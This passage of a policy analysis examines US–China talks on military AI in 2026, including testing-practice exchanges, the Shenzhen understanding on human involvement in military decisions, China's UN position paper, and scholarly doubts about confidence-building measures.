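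UDN reported that the second dialogue was due to take place on 27 November, and that officials were preparing it within the trade talks and had discussed the agenda and participants. Two and a half weeks before that date, an American minister spoke publicly of plans to exchange testing practices, but it is unclear whether the dialogue took place or, if it did, whether anyone discussed testing.

Bessent and He can discuss model testing in general, but neither oversees the armed forces or their testers. The two armed forces have their own channel, a working group on crisis communication, which met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's short account, in Yicai's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), mentions improving communication and avoiding misjudgment, but not AI. The American account, as relayed in UDN's *深圳APEC「川習三會」前 中美政黨、軍事加強對話* (2026),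 adds that the group discussed further channels and how to communicate quickly.

The civilian talks have AI on the agenda, but the military talks, judging by these accounts, do not. Neither might therefore cover whether an armed drone at a border returns when recalled. The easiest fix would be to send one or two military test engineers to the civilian dialogue, or to add AI incidents to the working group's agenda. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, which would be another suitable place to address the issue.

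### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The November understanding on military AI is known mainly from Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

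These are two different promises. The first covers a patrol drone that fires at three soldiers, since firing is a military decision. The second might not, because shooting at three soldiers is hardly a major operation. The drone could then open fire by itself and start the kind of crisis both governments say they want to avoid. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approved the whole mission the day before.

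Neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the official Chinese news agency, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His call is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't refer specifically to military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

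The nuclear statement of November 2024 was narrower, because it concerned one decision that very few people can make, and firmer, because both governments recorded it in writing. It is easier to keep because a president has little reason to delegate that decision to a machine, while a commander whose drones have lost their radio links has strong reasons to let them continue on their own.

US and Chinese experts had already anticipated the problem of vague wording. In proposals published shortly before the September summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two sides couldn't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or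 important infrastructure. The Straits Times describes the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, and neither government has officially endorsed them. They come from a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019, which is separate from the one that produced the 22 testing practices.

### China's stated position

China's main official text on the subject is still the position paper it gave to the United Nations in December 2021. In it, China calls for more effort to regulate military uses of AI and asks states, especially the major powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Lonergan quotes the paper's warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and undermine "strategic mutual trust".

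The paper does touch on assurance, asking states to make AI more secure, reliable and controllable, to improve their ability to assess its safety, and to keep weapons under human control so that people can suspend them at any time. This is quite close to the American declaration of 2023, which also asks for testing and a way to switch systems off. The two governments apparently agree that military AI should work properly.

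The disagreement is more about who sets the rules and who has to hold back. Giving up "absolute military advantage", as one appeal proposes, would require more restraint from whichever country is ahead, and Trump says that is the United States. American export controls are another grievance. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder why the United States wants to exchange advice on testing models while trying to stop China from training them.

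Chinese officials also say openly that AI is a source of military strength. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's army wants to use AI to decide faster and act before its opponents. A promise to keep humans involved is hard to reconcile with that aim, or with Hegseth's wish to remove "blockers" in the Pentagon.

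Chinese academics have been more forthcoming than their government, although their views are not official policy. Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese army, proposed confidence-building measures for AI in 2020 and cited the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. Xiao thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. CISS, the Tsinghua centre where she is deputy director, has also published a bleaker assessment, in which lack of trust is the main obstacle. It warns that when trust is low, one side may mistake the other's technical failure for an intentional act. Horowitz and Scharre described the same fear from the American side five years earlier.

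### Lonergan's doubts

Lonergan treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, and judges them by the record of earlier ones. Her first doubt is that such measures have no enforcement or verification, so either side can abandon them with few consequences. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures that states had renewed as recently as 2011.

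She also worries that holding talks can become an end in itself and push aside the smaller security benefits they were meant to produce. The US–China record gives some support for this concern. After the September agreement, much of the public discussion was about the date of the next meeting, and the two governments agreed to use the term "super intelligence" before either explained what counted as an incident.

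Some of Lonergan's doubts are about AI itself. It is a general-purpose technology, so cheating is hard to detect and states don't want to reveal what they can do. They are also reluctant to accept limits because they are unsure how much military advantage AI will bring. Lonergan raises these points mainly against arms control treaties. They are weaker objections to an exchange of testing procedures, which limits nobody's weapons and doesn't require either side to reveal its best results.

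Her argument also offers some hope, because a channel built for one danger can serve for another, provided that it already exists and both sides answer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to computer incidents. President Obama used the link between the centres in October 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference. But one side may not answer, as when the Chinese military refused to take an American call during the balloon crisis of 2023.

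Lonergan adds that even a broken promise can be useful, because the breach may give early warning of trouble. But this works only if the promise is specific enough for other states to notice a breach. If China and the United States agreed to notify each other within 24 hours when an armed drone crosses a border by mistake, a missed notification could be such a warning. The Shenzhen understanding can't provide this kind of warning, because nobody outside a command post can see whether a human was "involved" in a decision.

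### Practice or principle?

One rough way to judge these arrangements is by what they would lead a test engineer to do differently. An engineer who took part in the AUKUS trials, or who follows the May 2025 data security guidance, could do quite a lot differently. The Political Declaration would give the engineer a reason to ask for more test time. The Shenzhen understanding wouldn't change the engineer's work until somebody defined its terms.

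By this standard, close allies exchange real practice, and they go well beyond it by sharing data and models. But they seem to share capabilities more easily than evidence that those capabilities are fit for use. The three AUKUS countries could pass a detection model between aircraft in 2023, and Britain can now train its models on Ukrainian battlefield data, while NATO has spent years working on a common way to certify such models. This is probably because a new model helps a commander immediately, while a shared test standard mostly prevents later problems.

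Nearly everything on the public record between the United States and China up to late November 2026 was a principle or a plan to talk. The incident channel and Bessent's proposal to compare methods for testing models came closest to an exchange of practices, and both would involve officials sharing how they work. But the channel had no published definition of an incident, and the proposal was about commercial models. Chinese and American academics had already gone further on military testing with their 22 practices.

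The governments may exchange more in private than they announce. The Soviet Union could use McNaughton's advice on nuclear locks without admitting it, and a Chinese tester can do the same with the Pentagon's manuals. Military officials who had agreed to tell each other about a malfunctioning drone might also prefer to keep the agreement private. But a private agreement can't reassure anyone who doesn't know about it, including a border commander who has a few minutes to decide whether a rival's drone fired by mistake.
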